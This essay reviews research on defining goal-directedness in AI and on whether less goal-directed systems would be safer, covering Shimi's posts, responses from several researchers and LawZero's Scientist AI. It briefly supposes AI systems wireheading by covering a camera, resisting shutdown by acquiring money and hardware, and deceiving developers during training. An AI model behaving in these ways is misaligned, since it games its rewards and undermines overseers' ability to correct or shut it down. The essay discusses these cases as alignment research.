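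Wireheading also depends only partly on goals. A cleaning robot that chooses actions for the reward they bring may follow the same steps as Omohundro's argument and work out that covering its camera earns more reward than cleaning. But the robot could also cover the camera by accident during training, receive a high reward and repeat the action, because training reinforces whatever preceded the reward. This requires no planning, so even a robot that looks up its actions in a table could learn to do it. A goal can also protect against wireheading if it is about the world and not the reward signal. Covering the camera doesn't help a robot whose goal is a clean floor, so making that robot less goal-directed could make it more likely to wirehead.

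John Wentworth made a broader objection in a comment on one of Shimi's June 2020 posts, arguing that goal-directedness is sufficient to make a misaligned AI dangerous but not necessary. An AI can be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making large and irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop. The behaviour does the harm, and goals are only one possible cause of it. Shimi accepted this criticism, and his August post is compatible with it because the post claims only that some safety problems go away. He later explained that he expected less goal-directed AI to be less likely to steal money and buy hardware so that nobody could shut it down, but he did not expect it to make fewer harmful mistakes. A system could therefore satisfy the safety constraint and still be too dangerous to use.

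### Whether one system can be both

Some designs aim for usefulness and safety by restricting how a system pursues its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles work this way, such as the principle that it's good to make money but not by fraud. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly relies mainly on an AI's motivation to reject rogue actions, and prefers to avoid giving the AI long-term aims of its own as far as possible. Such a system could work hard at its task and might score high on the 2025 measure, in which case any safety it had would not come from a low score.

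The clearest current attempt to build less goal-directed AI is Bengio's "Scientist AI", which LawZero is developing. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and increase the third. This may not work if Gwern is right that intelligence itself benefits from agency.

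In June 2026 Bengio and 15 colleagues set out the mathematical case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design's central system only estimates how probable statements are. As LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains, it is trained to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals. Training also never rewards it for its answers' effects on the world. This feature, called consequence invariance, addresses the problem, described by Gwern, that a system that only answers questions could make its job easier by making the world simpler and more predictable. Separate, auditable code handles any actions, such as web searches, and a safety check withholds answers that seem too risky.

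LawZero argues that the predictor could cause serious harm only through coordinated dishonesty across many answers. Nothing in training pushes it towards this, and the training objective penalizes the inaccurate probabilities it would need to give. LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If the assumptions hold, this comes close to what Shimi wanted, because accuracy would both make the system useful and keep it from scheming.

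But the Scientist AI may not count as less goal-directed. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, a predictor that uses all its abilities to predict accurately scores 1, the maximum, for that goal. To place such a predictor below the threshold, a definition would have to discount goals that concern only a system's own answers, much as Shimi's idea of locality separates the thermostat from the paperclip maximiser.

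Accuracy is also only part of being competitive. LawZero expects the predictor to help scientists form hypotheses and to block harmful actions by other AI systems. These are useful jobs, but neither replaces an agent that does a whole task by itself, and an agent supervised by the predictor is still as goal-directed as before. LawZero is therefore working on agents built around the predictor. Bengio believes these agents can keep the safety guarantees, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. The June paper doesn't establish this, because its guarantees cover only goals that arise within the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor. The experiments that would test the paper's assumptions are still proposals.

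Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically sound in practice as it is in theory. They also argue that leading AI systems are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million.

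## How the criteria changed within a year

### Results short of a definition

In August 2020 Shimi counted only two things as success, a definition that works or an argument that none does. Three months later, in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, he set a less demanding aim, "deconfusion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, uses this term for making a concept clear enough that people can reason about it without talking nonsense. Shimi would still welcome a mathematical definition, but he would also accept a breakdown of the concept into simpler informal parts, a list of agreed examples with different degrees of goal-directedness, or a list of properties and how they relate to intuitions about the concept.

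These results are easier to get, but most of them can't serve the purpose Shimi had in mind in August. A ranking of fifty systems gives f(s) only for those fifty, but the safety constraint covers every system below the threshold t. Breaking the concept into parts could be more useful. If researchers found that caring about the distant future makes systems hoard resources, they could look for that part and leave the rest of the concept vague.

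Shimi also gave new reasons to want the concept. In August he valued it as a way to test Shah's two propositions, but in November he argued that, whether or not Shah was right, it would help nearly every approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Many of Shimi's reasons concern overseeing AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks could check a network for goal-directedness if they knew what to look for. Some alignment proposals split a hard question among many AI helpers, one of which might manipulate the final answer. Manipulation probably takes long-term planning, so he thought checking the helpers for goal-directedness might catch it. The same check might expose a model that behaves well in training in order to deceive its developers, since long-term planning may be easier to detect than deception itself.

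Overseers need a way to measure goal-directedness in an actual system, which the August post didn't ask for. Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence would be little use to them directly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that does a certain job, and no algorithm can compute that in general. A definition could therefore fit the intuitions and meet both constraints without helping anyone monitor an AI.

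The other reasons are theoretical. Shimi hoped a clearer concept would narrow down which utility functions count as goals and serve as a building block for theories of agency and optimization. In a comment on the post, Wentworth suggested one way to narrow them, based on the idea that people's goals are about high-level objects such as cars and trees, not individual atoms.

### Starting from the risk arguments

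Kokotajlo objected to the January 2021 literature review that the research should look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, regardless of people's intuitions about goals. If no such definition exists, he wrote, the arguments are wrong, and that would be good news.

Shimi replied that proving there is no such definition looks extremely hard. He proposed instead to formalize the cluster of similar ideas that people seem to have in mind when they talk about goal-directedness, then check whether the risk arguments hold for the result. If the arguments failed there, he would take that as strong evidence that they fail in general. He called this a bet, and said Shah was less convinced by it. Shimi guessed that the arguments work for some definition near the cluster. He was much less sure what a system with little goal-directedness would look like, or whether it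 could compete.

Kokotajlo answered that the best evidence that no such concept exists would be a serious but failed attempt to find it. He wouldn't be fully satisfied if the arguments failed under Shimi's definition until someone had tried hard to make them work.

The difficulty Shimi raised also applies to his own negative answer from the previous August, which likewise claims that no definition will do. But his claim is narrower than Kokotajlo's. Shimi claims that every definition close to the intuitions breaks at least one of the two constraints, so anyone gathering evidence for this only has to search near the intuitions, as he planned to do. Kokotajlo's claim covers every possible definition, however strange, and a few failures near the intuitions are weak evidence about the strange ones. Shimi's bet is therefore a reasonable way to approach his own question but not Kokotajlo's.

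### Why Shimi preferred to start from intuitions

Shimi then explained his reasons in a separate post. He had originally planned to use two approaches and expected them to meet in the middle. The forward approach starts from intuitions about goals and builds a definition, while the backward approach starts from the risk arguments and works out what property they rely on. He had since lost interest in the backward approach and stopped working on it.

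Shimi explained why by trying the backward approach on Omohundro's argument for convergent subgoals. Omohundro claims that AI systems will want to improve themselves and to be rational. Shimi found that both claims rely on goal-directed systems doing things that clearly make them better at reaching their goals. He said the same of the other subgoals on Omohundro's list and of every other risk argument he knew that used the concept of goal-directedness. The backward approach therefore arrives at "trying to accomplish a goal", which is where the forward approach begins. He concluded that researchers should define the concept first, then test the definition against intuitions, and only then test it against the risk arguments.

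This argument shows that the risk arguments depend on goal-directedness, but not that they depend on every part of it. For instance, an agent that gathers resources for next year must also have a goal that lasts until then, which the psychologists' concept doesn't require. Examining the risk arguments one at a time helps to choose among the intuitions, but Shimi's summary of those arguments was too general to show this.

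Kokotajlo worried that testing definitions against intuitions would rule out some that work well for the risk arguments. He thought intuitions should guide the search, but that a definition shouldn't have to match them. Shimi agreed, and said that a definition could drop some of the intuitions if it worked for the arguments. This was a large concession, because five months earlier, in August 2020, he had wanted to optimize fit to intuitions.

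### Ngo's cluster of traits

Richard Ngo, who had written his own account of goals and agency in AI, doubted that the two approaches were really different. He argued that the forward approach will miss important ideas if it uses only intuitions about people, and that it is already close to the backward approach if it uses intuitions about superintelligent machines.

Ngo also rejected the search for a fundamental property. He expected agency to have no formal definition, just as tables and democracy have none. He saw it as a loose cluster of traits, and thought researchers should work out which traits are worth including, how they interact and what produces each one. He wanted to find the traits that make an AI system much more dangerous but add little to its abilities, and then design training that keeps them from developing.

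Like Shimi's constraints, this plan aims for systems that are both useful and safe. Removing a trait that adds danger but little ability would make a system safer and leave it useful. But Ngo's plan doesn't need a single score f(s). A system could plan far ahead without seeking resources, and nobody would have to decide whether its f(s) falls below t.

Shimi conceded that he had been growing less sure of his distinction between forward and backward, and that Ngo had convinced him it didn't hold. He still thought there was probably a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, that researchers could adapt to different uses. His model was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who formalizes ideas such as knowledge and causation and then adjusts them to the problem at hand, even if the result seems odd compared with ordinary usage.

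If Ngo is right, the negative answer becomes hard to interpret. Researchers might fail to find a good definition because less goal-directed systems aren't safe and useful, in which case Shah was wrong. Or they might fail because no single formula captures goal-directedness, just as none captures "table", in which case Shah could still be right about some of the traits in the cluster. The August 2020 post offers no way to tell the two apart.

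### The danger of formalizing too early

By the summer of 2021, Shimi, who had trained in theoretical computer science, was warning other researchers that people from such backgrounds rush to write down a formula because mathematics feels more like real work. They then study the formula and forget to check whether it still matches the concept they started with. He admitted doing this himself in an earlier post on goal-directedness, where Wentworth had pointed it out.

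Shimi also warned against judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. He thought an elegant definition that loses an important detail is worse than an ugly one that keeps it, and that people rarely need the most general statement. This doesn't conflict with Kosoy's call for simplicity, which he had quoted with approval the year before, since she also wanted theories to fit what they describe, but it suggests he would give up simplicity before fit.

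Shimi recommended putting off mathematics for a while, collecting positive and negative examples, and imagining that one's favourite definition is wrong, then looking for where it fails. For instance, he had looked for cases where his current formalization could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. The later maximum entropy measure has a similar weakness. He advised philosophers to try more mathematical models instead, because they are already suspicious enough of formulas.

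Wentworth recommended starting from one application, working out what it needs from the concept, and then doing the same for others. He generally didn't expect a good result from fewer than three applications, and compared the process to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from several places.

This advice reverses the plan of August 2020, which put formalization first.

### Four applications as criteria

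In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (August 2021), Shimi withdrew his case against the backward approach. He had been arguing that deconfusion should always start from applications, but also that deconfusing goal-directedness should not. "I was wrong," he wrote about the second claim. By ignoring applications, he had gone off on tangents with no way to check whether they mattered, and had missed research directions that even a quick look at the applications would have turned up. He now named four applications and derived a requirement from each.

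**Convergent subgoals.** Under the new criterion, a system with low goal-directedness shouldn't have convergent subgoals, but a highly goal-directed system may or may not have them. High goal-directedness is therefore necessary for these subgoals but may not be sufficient. The necessity claim restates half of the old safety constraint, since "every system below t lacks these subgoals" is logically equivalent to "every system with these subgoals is at or above t". The new version settles whether Shimi meant "every" and allows for designs such as shutdown-seeking AI. To find the necessary conditions, Shimi planned to compare systems that have each subgoal with systems that lack it, and to study the assumptions behind Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking.

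**Replacing optimal policies.** Researchers often reason about AI with goals as if it always took the best possible action, but real systems don't. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go very well but not perfectly, and the perfect strategy may depend on tricks that only an exhaustive search would find. Shimi worried that researchers who assume perfect play might waste time on problems that only a perfect system would have, or might expect a problem to appear only in perfect systems when competent ones already have it.

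A quantilizer picks at random from its better options, so it can behave very differently from a perfect maximizer. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible actions and the one it rates highest is a catastrophic trick. A perfect maximizer always takes that action, while a quantilizer that gives each of the top 100 actions an equal chance takes it 1% of the time. Shimi wanted to replace the assumption of perfect play with goal-directedness plus some competence. The definition would have to include competent but imperfect systems, and average chess players too, while excluding some policies. This brought him back to the idea behind focus, that goal-directedness is more about really trying than about succeeding.

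**Inner alignment.** *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes how training might produce a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. Shimi expected some models to be dangerous in the same way without any internal search or explicit goal. He therefore wanted the paper's arguments to apply to any goal-directed model, and he wanted goal-directedness to be less confusing than the paper's own concept.

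An **approval-directed system** does whatever it predicts its overseer would approve of most. Paul Christiano and Shah had both suggested that such a system would be less goal-directed than a pure maximizer, because its goal is more flexible and it wouldn't have the same convergent subgoals. Shimi shared this intuition but couldn't find a convincing argument for it, so he required that approval-directed systems score low, or at least lower than maximizers.

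Two of the requirements limit the concept from opposite sides. Consider only trained systems. Let H be those that count as highly goal-directed, C those with convergent subgoals, and R those to which the inner alignment arguments apply. (The notation is again not Shimi's.) Then the definition must satisfy:

**C ⊆ H ⊆ R**

Calling every system goal-directed would satisfy the left half, and calling none goal-directed would satisfy the right half. Requiring both halves rules out the first definition unless R contains everything, and the second unless C is empty. The two halves can also conflict. Suppose a chatbot resists being shut down only because it imitates people in its training text, and has no objective of its own. If this counts as a convergent subgoal, the chatbot belongs to C but probably not to R, in which case no definition can satisfy both requirements. Someone would have to argue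 that imitated self-preservation isn't the kind of subgoal Shimi meant, or give up one of the requirements.

The most important criterion dropped since 2020 is the usefulness constraint. None of the four requirements tests whether a less goal-directed system can compete, although this was half of what Shimi had wanted to find out. The closest is the requirement that approval-directed systems score low, since their supporters hope they will be useful, but a low score doesn't make them useful. That requirement also assumes part of what Shah's critics dispute, and it would rule out a definition that gave these systems a high score even if that definition were right. Wireheading is also no longer on the list.

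### Rogers's project

In 2022 Morgan Rogers began working on the problem under Shimi's supervision, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Rogers started from the idea that a system is goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does. Rogers also hoped for continuity, meaning that a small change in the system's behaviour, its surroundings or the available information shouldn't change its goal-directedness score much. The maximum entropy measure of 2024 doesn't meet this demanding condition.

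In one of Rogers's examples, an agent collects some objects from a group that all look identical, apparently choosing at random. If an observer may assume that the chosen objects share a hidden property, the agent seems to have a simple goal. But an observer who is free to invent such properties could find goals almost anywhere.

If we explain a trapped wasp's behaviour only by a goal, we might conclude that it wanted to be trapped. In *Goal-directedness: imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs*, Rogers proposed adding constraints on the agent to the explanation. For example, the wasp might want food but not know what the trap is. This separates goals from competence, as Shimi had tried to do with focus. But constraints have to count against an explanation, because otherwise we could say that a stone wants to fly but lacks the ability. Rogers went on to study ways of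 measuring complexity, including how many simple pieces it takes to build something from a given starting point.

Rogers planned to combine these parts in later posts, but no finished definition seems to have followed. The page for the series, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, still describes it as an "ongoing attempt" to lay a foundation for analysing the risk arguments. Shimi doesn't seem to have published a retrospective either. When a commenter on the August 2021 post asked for one covering what he had done right and wrong, he replied that he could probably write it after some rereading.

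### Whether there is a concept to find

Turner, whose theorems Shimi had hoped to build on, later became sceptical of much of the field's vocabulary. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he argues that words such as "reward" and "agent" suggest things about AI systems that nobody has shown to be true. In a footnote, he says he finds something odd, though he can't say what, about people who worry about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they don't know exactly what these are, and set out to deconfuse the idea.

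One commenter's explanation was that people trying to define goal-directedness don't have enough evidence that it is a natural concept with a precise definition. The commenter said it may be just a handy abstraction, in which case trying to deconfuse it would be like trying to deconfuse "chair". The commenter also compared these people to someone who announces that a dragon lives in a blank part of a map, then admits to not knowing what a dragon is.

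Another participant partly accepted the comparison with chairs, but replied that AI agents already pursue goals in the ordinary sense, even if those goals are just instructions in plain language. Elsewhere, a defender of the research argued that people will almost inevitably build AI that fits the description "goal-directed optimizer". A critic replied that it is easy to predict AI that acts autonomously, but that the classic theory also depends on the AI having a particular kind of internal structure that plans by consequences. The defender answered that competition will push people to build goal-directed AI, and that a larger system of people and machines may pursue goals even if no single AI does.

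This objection differs from that of Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. How natural a concept is does not determine how easy it is to measure. For example, the set of objects that weigh more than 50 kilograms is arbitrary, but it is easy to check whether an object belongs to it.

The comparison with chairs repeats Ngo's point about tables, and it is a stronger objection to the 2020 specification than to the 2021 one. In 2020 Shimi wanted one definition that came as close as possible to the intuitions, but if the intuitions are only loosely related, several quite different definitions could be equally close. In 2021 he needed only a class of systems that works in certain arguments, and an arbitrary-looking class could do that. But Wentworth's comparison with a map assumes that the different applications all need the same class. If each needed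 a different one, that would be good evidence for the sceptics, and researchers would do better with a separate, narrower concept for each use.
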